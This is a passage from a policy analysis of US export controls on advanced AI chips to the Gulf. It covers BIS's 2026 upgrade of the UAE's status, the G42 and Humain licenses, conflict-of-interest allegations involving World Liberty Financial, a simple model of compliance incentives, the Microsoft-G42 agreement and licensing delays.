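Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company and, if it is approved, to start adding it to the list. BIS says it will judge companies that want to use STA case by case, based on US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record.

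This procedure is shorter than ordinary licensing and involves fewer people. It gives the Defense and Energy Departments no stated role and provides no route for appeals. It seems odd to give it the lighter review, because a license covers a particular transaction, while a place on the list covers any number of chips until BIS removes it. The Commerce Secretary can consult anyone and BIS can amend the list at any time, but the Pentagon has no right to be heard.

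BIS classified the rule as "not significant" for White House regulatory review. It expected about 50 fewer license applications a year, which would save 25 hours of paperwork and $950.

### Why BIS says the UAE earned it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave reasons that mostly concern the wider relationship between the United States and the UAE. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and the armed groups Iran supports, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US military campaign against Iran. It also cited trade and investment. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) repeats the military reasons and adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure.

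In the rule, BIS values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. The figure in official US statistics is in the tens of billions, so BIS probably included financial holdings or pledges.

Only one of the reasons concerns what happens to a chip after delivery, which makes it the most relevant to diversion. BIS described the UAE as a regional leader in running its own export control system and noted that a US export control officer works there with the Emirati authorities, but it gave no supporting figures, such as the number of inspections or seizures. BIS also praised the UAE as a global logistics hub, while acknowledging that illicit buyers might try to exploit its role as a hub.

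The mix of reasons affects what other governments learn from the rule, because a country could copy an export control system more easily than it could play a similar supporting role in a war with Iran.

### Free access, or access for a few?

Early reports emphasized how much the rule allowed. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that Washington had loosened controls on the UAE, boosting relations between the two allies. In Italy, Mattone (2026) wrote in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 could buy the most advanced processors "without limits", though it had nine months to become American.

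Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reads the same text more narrowly. It stresses that STA is "entity-limited" in the UAE, meaning that the country's new status allows better treatment only for entities listed in Supplement No. 8. An exporter who relied on the UAE's A:5 status alone to ship chips to an unlisted company would break the law.

Mattone is right about G42, since its entry on the list has no cap, and the lawyers are right about the thousands of Emirati companies that the list leaves out. The lawyers' reading is the better guide to compliance, but the press was closer to right about how many chips can enter the UAE, because the government, G42 and eight of the world's largest technology companies probably account for most of the demand.

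Some large buyers fall outside the list. One is Aleria, an Emirati firm that BIS did not name in July, whose expansion is covered in CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). The expansion includes a new data center in the United States, so some of the 16,000 chips may not be for Abu Dhabi. Unless Aleria has since joined the list, its sellers need a license for any chips that go to Abu Dhabi.

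### Saudi Arabia's position in December 2026

Saudi Arabia has received no equivalent upgrade. It is still in group D:4, so each sale of AI chips there needs a license, and the November 2026 rule wrote that requirement back into the regulations, according to Morrison Foerster.

One odd result is that xAI, Elon Musk's company, can receive Nvidia chips without a license in the UAE but needs one for the same chips in Saudi Arabia. Musk announced in November 2025 that xAI would develop a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain. The November 2026 rule exempts many American-headquartered buyers, but only in the five countries it added to the license requirement, which include Malaysia and Brazil.

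On November 23, 2026, Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate there. QAI's share is nearly three times what Commerce publicly approved for Saudi Arabia's Humain. The agreement would put Qatar ahead of Saudi Arabia, but BIS still has to carry it out.

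### What has arrived

Commerce has not published a running total of chips shipped to either country, so the evidence on deliveries comes mainly from companies, which tend to publicize good news.

Some chips are certainly running in Saudi Arabia. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported at the end of August that systems built on AMD's MI355X, a competitor to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, were serving Humain's customers. The MI355X is powerful enough to need a license. Commerce approved Humain's chips in GB300 "equivalents", so these chips may count toward the 35,000, though Commerce has not said so.

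Most of the Nvidia chips seem not to have been installed yet. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a program of about 27,000 chips, starting in the fourth quarter, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Of the 84 megawatts involved, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The program could fit within the license for 35,000 chips that Humain had won a year earlier, if the new chips are GB300s and Humain had not used too much of the license on AMD systems.

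Power, rather than licensing, may be what holds Humain back. In November 2026 it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. The smaller loan, up to $293 million, pays for chips that draw about 25 megawatts in total, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At 3.1 kilowatts each, that is around 8,000 chips. The larger loan pays for substations and power lines to support up to a gigawatt, which Nexithon Technologies takes as evidence that Saudi Arabia lacks timely power connections more than it lacks chip deals. Even the full gigawatt would run only about half of the 600,000 chips Humain announced.

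The UAE is further ahead, at least in American-run facilities, given what Microsoft had already installed there by late 2025. G42's own flagship project is less advanced than its publicity suggests. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still "expected" to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). That is a fifth of the cluster and 4 percent of the campus that the two presidents unveiled in May 2025. By late October, G42 had not needed a license for more than three months, so US permission was no longer the obvious bottleneck.

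## Do the Gulf approvals show that the controls are negotiable?

By the time G42 could import chips without a license, the UAE had promised large investments in the United States and supported it in a war. A company tied to the UAE's national security adviser had also bought into the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Critics expect other governments to draw a lesson from this. Their argument has three premises:

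- The Gulf states got access in return for things that have nothing to do with keeping chips away from China.
- Other governments can see this.
- Those governments will therefore expect to bargain for chips, and will put less effort into meeting US security conditions.

In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy come closest to making the full argument that the approvals show the controls are negotiable. They write that the UAE won its July 2026 upgrade with "no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia", and that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states "will no doubt seek a similar arrangement".

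Members of Congress have focused on what the UAE gave in return, because they suspect corruption. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 5, quoting experts who had called the decision "impossible to justify on national security or economic grounds". She also raised the question of precedent, asking whether BIS planned to give group A:5 status to more countries that belong to none of the international export control regimes.

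When Trump announced the first deals in May 2025, China hawks in both parties were suspicious of the Gulf states' close trade ties with China, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). A month earlier, Adamson (2025) had warned the administration about "mounting Emirati courtship" for chips in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*.

Some supporters of the approvals also expect other governments to learn from them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists a "regulatory precedent" among the benefits of the November 2025 licenses. The dispute is over what lesson other governments will draw, which depends on what the UAE actually gave in return for its chips.

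### Investment and war

Investment was an undisputed part of the bargain. After the May 2025 deals, CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that White House AI adviser David Sacks had advertised "a matching investment provision" that would pay for American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in UAE". The Commerce Department then reportedly held back G42's chips while it pressed the UAE to fulfill its pledges.

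The investment does serve one purpose of the older controls. The diffusion rule would have made American cloud companies keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. If the UAE pays for a gigawatt in America for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, half of the combined capacity will also be in the United States. But building data centers in America doesn't make the chips in Abu Dhabi less likely to be diverted. The UAE could also count projects that its funds would have backed anyway.

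The war mattered only for the July 2026 upgrade, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia already had their first licenses when the US and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and chair of G42, approached the White House directly once the fighting started. He and other Emirati officials took India as their model because it had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major US defense partner in 2016.

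The Emirati government's explanation is similar. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026) credits decades of cooperation in technology, security, trade and investment, and cites a US trade surplus of $23.8 billion with the UAE. The statement doesn't mention China, and neither do the reasons BIS gave for the upgrade. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, praised the UAE's help against Iran but told the Journal that it didn't prove the country could "keep a data center secure".

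Fighting alongside the United States was evidently not enough to earn A:5 status. Israel took part in the same strikes and is still outside the group, as Freifeld noted. Israel already gets AI chips without a license, so it had less to gain from A:5 status, but joining would widen its access to other controlled goods.

Security was also part of the negotiations. In May 2025 the UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to a White House statement quoted by The Cipher Brief, and the November licenses came with security and reporting requirements. Critics therefore overstate their case if they mean that the UAE got its chips only in return for money and military help. The record supports the narrower claim that the United States demanded things unrelated to chip security and delayed or granted access partly on the basis of those demands.

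### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, a company associated with Tahnoon, agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, compiles press accounts of this deal and those that followed.

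House Oversight Democrats (2026) report that about $187 million of the initial $250 million installment went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated with Witkoff. Trump personally owns 70 percent of one of the family entities. G42's chief executive and its general counsel took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump and Zach Witkoff.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX, an Emirati investment company that Tahnoon also controls, would invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency that World Liberty had issued.

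| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | Tahnoon-linked company agrees to buy 49 percent of World Liberty | No, The Wall Street Journal revealed it on January 31, 2026 |
| May 2025 | MGX's Binance investment | Yes |
| May 2025 | End of the diffusion rule's enforcement; US-UAE agreement on AI | Yes, but chip numbers came from unnamed sources |
| November 19, 2025 | Commerce authorizes chips for G42 and Humain | Yes, but not the detailed security terms |
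| February 2026 | US and Israeli strikes on Iran begin | Yes |
| July 10, 2026 | UAE joins A:5; G42 no longer needs licenses | Yes |

Critics infer from this sequence that the money bought the chip approvals. The senators' staff write only that the administration's decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. They list ten decisions that benefited the UAE, including an arms sale, the approval of a G42 investment in the American chipmaker Cerebras and a pardon for the founder of Binance.

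The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests because it includes only decisions that favored the UAE and does not compare the UAE with other Gulf states. One of the ten decisions, ending the diffusion rule, removed caps for most of the world, although the Council on Foreign Relations says the administration ended the rule partly to allow chip exports to the Gulf.

The House Democrats overstate the May 2025 agreement when they call it an approval of 500,000 chips. It was only a preliminary plan, and G42's first license, issued six months later, covered far fewer chips.

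Two facts weigh against the idea that the stake secured that license. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance on the same day in November 2025, and the World Liberty allegations don't involve Saudi Arabia. G42 also waited ten months after the purchase, during which Commerce licensed chips for American companies in the UAE. Neither fact rules out influence, since a payment can create goodwill without speeding up approval.

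The July 2026 upgrade fits the allegation better. It favored the UAE over Saudi Arabia and freed G42 from licensing, and BIS made a point of promising favorable review for MGX. Commerce staff had reportedly warned that the technology could reach China, and Warren cites a Politico report that the administration overruled them. But the war could also explain the favoritism, and overruling the staff would show that political appointees made the decision, but not why.

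Trump has denied knowing about the investment, and a company spokesperson said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in it, according to Catenaa's *Warren, Kim demand CFIUS probe of UAE crypto deal* (2026). The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The payments raise a serious question of conflict of interest, but no one has proven that they influenced the approvals. The letters and the staff report contain no direct evidence, such as a message or a witness, that the stake changed an export decision.

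Credibility depends on what other governments believe as well as on what happened. In 2025 they didn't know about the stake, so it can't have affected how they interpreted the first two approvals, although the Binance deal was public. By July 2026 they did know, and a foreign official could reasonably suspect that a private payment had helped secure approvals, even if it hadn't.

### The letter to Lutnick

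On August 19, 2026, two senior House Democrats wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain Commerce's actions. They were Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees export controls, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the full Foreign Affairs Committee. Their letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026) followed up on a July 14 hearing with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Kessler testified that he had not discussed UAE export restrictions with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. He did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had.

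The letter contains six requests:

- whether Lutnick had ever had such a conversation
- whether Trump or White House staff had asked for the reclassification
- whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had signed off
- a description of the review process, with the memoranda and any record of dissent
- which specific changes in Emirati conduct, including toward China, had persuaded the department that the risk was gone
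- the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion

The question about Emirati conduct is the most useful for judging credibility. If the Commerce Department could point to a Chinese contract that G42 had canceled or a smuggling network that Emirati police had shut down, other governments would know what the UAE had done to earn the approvals.

Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked for answers by September 2, but Commerce does not appear to have replied publicly. The department's inspector general also does not appear to have published any findings in response to the House Democrats' February request for an investigation. Silence toward the minority party is common in Washington and is not a sign of guilt, but it means other governments can judge only by the publicly stated reasons.

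The letter itself wrongly describes countries in groups D:3 and D:4 as subject to US arms embargoes, but the arms-embargoed countries are in D:5. The UAE came off lists for chemical, biological and missile concerns, so the upgrade was a smaller change than the letter implies.

Kamlager-Dove and Meeks also complain that Commerce gave no justification. It gave several, but almost none concerned diversion. The two lawmakers also fault the department for not showing that the UAE had "fully cut off AI and technology cooperation with China". Germany and South Korea, both in Country Group A:5, would fail that test.

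### When does it pay to comply?

A small model helps separate approvals that weaken a control from those that strengthen it. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose access to chips is worth B to a government, and meeting US security conditions costs it c. The government gets access with probability r if it complies and with probability q if it doesn't. Complying is then worth rB − c on average, and holding out is worth qB. The government complies when:

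(r − q)B > c

With B = 10 and c = 4, the gap between r and q has to be more than 0.4.

| What the government expects | r | q | Value of complying | Value of holding out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdouts rarely get chips | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | Comply |
| Holdouts often get chips | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 | 7 | Hold out |
| Hardly anyone gets chips | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | Hold out |

The critics fear a move from the top row to the middle one, where compliance is as likely to bring chips as before but no longer improves a government's chances enough to justify the effort. The bottom row shows the opposite danger, where licenses are so rare, even for those who meet the terms, that a government has no reason to spend money on meeting them. Approving a country that has complied raises r and can move everyone else up to the top row.

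An approval therefore weakens a control only if it raises q more than r. Even then, it changes a government's behavior only if r − q falls below c/B, the minimum gap that government needs.

Investment pledges complicate this, because a government may be able to pay for access. Suppose a payment costing 3 raises a holdout's chance of getting chips from 0.1 to 0.7. Paying without complying is then worth 7 − 3 = 4, which is still less than the 5 it gets from complying. If the payment costs only 1, paying without complying is worth 6, which is more than complying. A government whose sovereign wealth fund expects to earn back most of its money from American data centers may be closer to the second case. A government with no such fund can't make the payment, so the UAE's example shouldn't change what it does.

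The United States can also demand payment as well as compliance. A government that pays 3 and complies ends up with 9 − 4 − 3 = 2. This is a worse deal than complying without paying, but it still beats the 1 the government gets for doing neither, so it has a reason to comply. The critics' case therefore depends on whether the UAE's investments and military help replaced security conditions or were added to them.

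In November 2025, as far as outsiders can tell, G42's investment commitments were added to its security conditions, because it had to satisfy the Commerce Department on both. In July 2026, the commitments look more like a replacement for those conditions, at least on paper, because G42 no longer needs the licenses that imposed them.

### What other governments could see

Applying the model to the UAE means asking what visible concessions the UAE had made on China before each approval, and whether an official in another capital, such as Kuala Lumpur or Riyadh, could have verified them.

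Before the May 2025 agreement, the only visible concession was G42's 2024 promise to break with Chinese suppliers. Even that was open to dispute, since the Senate Democrats cite reporting that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm. The agreement included general language barring Chinese companies from the chips, but NDTV reported that some senior US officials thought too many details were unresolved and wanted legally binding provisions before anyone announced a deal. Other governments could see that the UAE had made promises about China, but not how Washington would enforce them.

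Over the next six months, the UAE made no obvious new concession on China. In July 2025, US officials were holding up the chips over fears of Chinese access and were considering new terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Middle East Eye. By October, the reported obstacle concerned Emirati investment. A foreign official following the news could easily have concluded that investment had settled a dispute that began over security.

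That October the Financial Times also reported an allegation that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the technology reportedly helped improve the targeting and flight systems of Chinese air-to-air missiles. Commerce authorized G42's chips about three weeks later. The allegation came from Biden-era intelligence, so the transfer may have happened before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers. If so, the license could have been a reward for that break. But Commerce didn't make that case in public, so outsiders saw only a damaging report followed by an approval.

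Before the July 2026 upgrade the UAE took two more visible steps. In January it joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the AI supply chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*. In February, as part of the same initiative, G42 announced a framework for securing exports of American chips and the facilities that use them. Both steps move the UAE closer to the United States, so Just Security's "no visible concessions" is slightly too strong if it covers the whole period. But joining a group is a small concession, and it doesn't show whether any Emirati company has given up a Chinese supplier or customer. The Senate Democrats add that G42's role in the framework lets it help write the standards by which others will judge it.

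G42 had also had little time to prove itself. According to Just Security, it had received only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size, before the July rule. BIS therefore can't have had much evidence about how G42 handled a large number of Nvidia's best chips, though it may have had years of other evidence about how the UAE handles sensitive goods.

Together, these events probably raised both r and q. A government looking at 2024 to November 2025 could see a company that broke with Chinese suppliers, waited and eventually got chips, which would encourage compliance. The July upgrade is harder to see as a reward for compliance, because the reasons BIS gave were mostly about war and investment, and it removed the license requirement before G42 had built up much of a record. The critics' argument is considerably stronger for July 2026 than for the earlier approvals.

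### Is this just how licensing works?

One defense of the approvals is that export licensing has always involved bargaining. Most administrations have handled the tension between security and trade by closely reviewing individual applications, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Even the diffusion rule, which had published caps, let a government negotiate to double its allowance. US law also allows BIS to weigh foreign policy, so rewarding an ally is within its powers.

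This is true, but it doesn't address what the two sides were bargaining over. If Washington asks a buyer for better locks and customer checks, the buyer learns that it can get chips by improving its security, but if Washington asks for investment, the buyer learns that it can get them by investing. The diffusion rule offered its doubled allowance in return for security assurances, not investment.

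Defenders can add that a bargain gives Washington continuing leverage. The United States could withdraw or limit licenses if a Gulf state broke its terms, as an earlier article in Just Security noted. In the model, this threat keeps q low for a government that takes the chips and then cheats. But the Gulf states have leverage too, because they could freeze their payments or turn back to Chinese suppliers. The more American companies build in Abu Dhabi, the more Washington would lose by carrying out its threat.

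### Is a wartime partner a special case?

If the UAE got its upgrade because it helped in a war, a government that can't offer similar help learns little about its own chances, so its r and q don't change. This argument is probably the best reply to the critics, and it fits the reasons BIS gave in July.

It can't explain the 2025 approvals, which came before the war. It also understates how governments use exceptions. The UAE itself cited India as a precedent, although India had joined three of the four export control regimes by the time it entered A:5 in 2018, and the UAE has joined none. If Emirati officials could cite a country with such a different record, Saudi officials can cite the UAE. Qatar's November 2026 agreement for up to 300,000 chips suggests that large deals are open to more than one partner, though it didn't change Qatar's export status.

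### Could there be secret conditions?

The UAE may have given up more than the public knows, since Abu Dhabi would have good reason not to advertise a break with Beijing. Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company owned mostly by American investors, which would give Washington more control over it.

Secret conditions could make the chips safe and still do little for credibility, because other governments can't imitate concessions they don't know about. The problem is smaller for governments that are negotiating with Washington. American officials can tell them privately what the UAE agreed to, and they can see what the United States asks of them. Qatar agreed to similar security terms, so its officials presumably know much more about G42's obligations than the public does. Governments that haven't started negotiating and are still deciding whether to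 remove Chinese equipment have the least information.

Other governments will get some public evidence when G42's approval expires in April 2027. If G42 comes under real American ownership by then, or loses its approval because it hasn't, they will see that at least one condition was binding. If BIS renews the approval with no visible change in who controls the company, they will have better grounds than they do now to think the terms are negotiable.

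## What is the case for deciding country by country and license by license?

Officials who defend the Gulf approvals say that export controls were lax before 2025 and deny that the approvals loosened them. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to rubber-stamp licenses, even for blacklisted companies. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for sales to companies on the Entity List, the bureau's blacklist of foreign buyers, and most were for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16, a drop of about 96 percent after adjusting for the shorter period.

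So the same officials can use discretion to say no. But the figures mostly concern Chinese buyers, while the Gulf dispute is about how officials treat a friendly buyer with Chinese connections. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of BIS's top job during Trump's first term, defends the bureau's handling of the Saudi and Emirati deals. She told Bloomberg that it had replaced Biden's country caps with stricter, confidential license terms and had "threaded the needle in such a beautiful way", according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. She may be right, but outsiders can't check because the terms are confidential.

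### A reason to improve

A fixed list gives a country little reason to change. The UAE was in group D:4 because of concerns about missiles, so nothing G42 did to its servers would have moved the country out. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that even close partners complained about the diffusion rule's tiers because nobody had told them whether the obstacle was politics, technical risk or how they might use the chips. An official who reviews applications one at a time can respond when a company sells its shares in Chinese companies or changes its suppliers.

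This is a good argument against country lists, but it is weaker against the diffusion rule as BIS wrote it, because that rule let companies earn large allowances by passing a security review and let governments double their caps by giving assurances. Case-by-case review adds the freedom to reward concessions that the drafters of a rule never thought of.

Deciding case by case also lets Washington include export controls in wider negotiations. BIS reports that several countries have promised, in trade agreements with the United States, to align their controls with American ones and to cooperate on enforcement. Those promises would have been harder to get under a blanket rule, though their value depends on how well each country's customs service enforces them.

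### Conditions for a particular data center

Two data centers in the same country can carry very different risks. Chavez compares two projects that Humain announced in May 2025. In one, Amazon will run the cloud service on its own servers, while in the other, Humain will own and run everything, including the Nvidia chips. A rule that treats Saudi Arabia as a single destination will probably be too strict for the Amazon project or too loose for the Humain one.

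Lutnick described a policy along these lines to senators in June 2025, telling them that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data center and its cloud. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that month that diversion was easier to police than critics supposed, because AI servers come in two-ton racks that an inspector can count. Counting racks deals with smuggling from a known site but doesn't stop a Chinese customer from logging in from Shenzhen, so the license terms have to cover remote users too.

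Tailoring has its own weakness, which Chavez calls drift. An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, some extra power and cooling, and later another building. Each step looks minor, so nobody reviews the whole site again, and the data center ends up much larger than the one US officials assessed. The diffusion rule's caps were crude, but they at least forced someone to keep a running total.

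### Would Huawei have filled the order?

Defenders also argue that if the United States refuses to sell, Gulf governments will buy Chinese technology. Chavez accepts that some American technology will leak from the Gulf and still prefers that to ceding the market. The Middle East Institute wants Washington to settle its standards soon, so that countries in East Africa and South Asia build on American hardware before Chinese firms reach them.

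The argument is weak for 2025. The best evidence against it is Kessler's statement to Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The UAE's preliminary deal was reportedly for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Huawei's entire output would have covered at most 40 percent of that, with weaker chips that Chinese companies also wanted. A refusal in 2025 would mostly have meant later and smaller data centers in Abu Dhabi.

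Kessler added at the same hearing that China was catching up quickly. If he is right, the argument gets stronger every year, and a government choosing a supplier now may care more about who can supply it in 2030 than who could in 2025.

### The next generation of chips

At that 2025 hearing, Representative Kamlager-Dove asked whether the Saudi and Emirati governments had signed agreements to keep American technology from China. Kessler didn't say yes, but replied that they were "very much aware" of the security requirements and that any chips would still need BIS approval. By his reasoning, what they had signed in May mattered less because BIS could still refuse the chips later.

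US leverage comes from chips that have not yet shipped. BIS can't repossess a server in Abu Dhabi, but an AI company that can't buy the next generation of chips falls behind within a couple of years, and it knows this. Chavez doubts that the threat of a cutoff is a good substitute for oversight, because revoking a license is politically difficult and financially expensive, and it happens after the damage is done.

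BIS has shown that it will withdraw a standing approval. In September 2025 it revoked the authorizations that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China receive American equipment without individual licenses. That makes the threat of withdrawal more believable, but it may weaken the assurance that companies that comply will keep their approvals. BIS presented the change as closing a loophole, not as punishing a violation, so a Gulf company could conclude that it can lose its approval even if it keeps every promise.

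### Microsoft and G42

The best example of what a negotiated arrangement can achieve predates the Trump administration. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on its board. American officials had worried for some time about G42's links to Huawei and other Chinese companies. Chavez's study has the fullest account of the terms:

| Party | What it gave |
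|---|---|
| G42 | Moved key systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud; agreed to exclude Chinese customers; removed Huawei equipment; sold stakes in Chinese technology companies |
| Microsoft | $1.5 billion and access to its cloud and AI software |
| US government | Input on the security terms; in September 2024, approval to export advanced chips to a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE |
| UAE government | Input on the security terms |

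Microsoft and G42 put their obligations into a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name is slightly misleading, because both governments helped shape the contract but the parties are the two companies. It commits them to follow US export law, raise security standards and prevent diversion. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

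Microsoft also considered what it called a "vault within a vault", a physically and digitally separate area for the chips and model weights inside G42's data center. Under the September 2024 approval, Microsoft employees run the cloud in G42's building. They don't have to wait for a US inspector to notice a suspicious user and could presumably cut that user off the same day, a safeguard that no ordinary export license comes close to providing.

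In the compliance model, this is an example of raising the reward for good behavior. Other companies could see that G42 made costly changes and that American chips followed within months.

How well G42 has complied is harder to say. Chavez treats the removal of Huawei equipment and the sale of Chinese stakes as done. But G42 took both steps voluntarily and outside the contract, so Microsoft may have no right to enforce them, and Senate Democrats dispute how clean the sale was. Neither company has published the agreement, an audit or the committee's findings. Nobody has reported a penalty or an arbitration case, which could mean that G42 kept its word or that any dispute stayed private. The Trump administration licensed more chips for Microsoft in 2025, so its officials were presumably satisfied, at least with Microsoft.

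The Microsoft deal is good evidence that the United States can safely put chips in the UAE if an American company operates them, but it is much weaker evidence about chips that G42 operates for itself. The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings, not G42's other projects. Commerce went beyond the arrangement that had produced the good record when it authorized up to 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025. A month earlier, Chavez had noted that Stargate UAE had no equivalent contract and that Humain's deal with Nvidia had no published security agreement.

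### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's answer to the charge that it only does one-off deals is a program to sell American AI abroad in packages. President Trump ordered it in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, and the Commerce Department invited proposals in April 2026. Each proposal comes from a consortium of companies that together offer hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications.

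The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires an American company to lead each consortium. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in, or controlled from, China or another "country of concern". This last condition makes part of what Washington had to negotiate with G42 a published requirement for every consortium.

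Selected groups get referrals for federal financing, priority when BIS reviews their license applications, and help from American diplomats in finding buyers, but they aren't promised a license. The program vets the sellers, and BIS still decides whether a particular buyer in a particular country may have the chips. The notice doesn't specify what a government, such as Kenya's or Saudi Arabia's, must do to be approved.

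Commerce's trade agency announced in July that the department had received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline. On November 16, Commerce selected the first 33 consortia for the scheme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Several companies lead more than one consortium, so the 33 have only 19 lead companies (IANS, 2026, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*). A second track opened on November 30 for groups pursuing a single foreign deal, and it doesn't require them to offer the full package.

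The department had said it would check each application for completeness within 14 business days and intended to decide within 60 days after that. A complete application filed on the last day should have had an answer by about September 20, but the first selections came eight weeks later.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the program will end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Washington would then spend diplomatic effort and cheap credit without getting security concessions in return. The notice partly addresses this concern by favoring markets where American support could steer a buyer away from Chinese technology, but it also lets Commerce pick a package for any market.

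### What discretion costs

Case-by-case review requires staff to assess each application, and the process has slowed. BIS took an average of 38 days to process a license application in fiscal 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025. It handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, roughly a fifth fewer than in 2023. Senator Warren blamed Lutnick and Kessler for the slowdown in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), but she compared 2025 only with 2023. BIS's report shows that 22 of the 24 extra days had appeared by 2024, when Biden was president. The bureau lost 43 days to a government shutdown in 2025, and a person familiar with its work told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15 percent that year.

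Exporters report waits much longer than 62 days. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026, 56 percent of firms reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 54 percent said they had lost business because of delays. Only 31 firms, most of them in semiconductors, gave substantive answers, and firms with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Sales to China may explain part of the delay, but the seven firms that didn't count China as a main market reported a median of 135 days.

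Both sets of figures could be accurate, because BIS's average covers only the applications it has finished. If it finishes 90 out of 100 in 40 days each and leaves the other ten pending for a year, the average stays at 40 days until it finishes one of those ten. There are signs of such a backlog. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) found applications that had been pending for one to two years, and only 30 percent of respondents thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines.

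A customer that waits ten months for approval may well buy from a Chinese supplier instead, just as it might after a denial. Long waits also affect the credibility of the controls, because a government that expects a long wait even if it complies has less reason to comply.

Staffing is part of the problem. The licensing and rulemaking unit had 218 positions in the fiscal 2025 budget request, and by April 2026 nearly a fifth of its employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers, according to Bloomberg. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior jobs had changed hands. BIS as a whole had lost 101 people, or 19 percent, since 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that congressional auditors found the bureau had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016.

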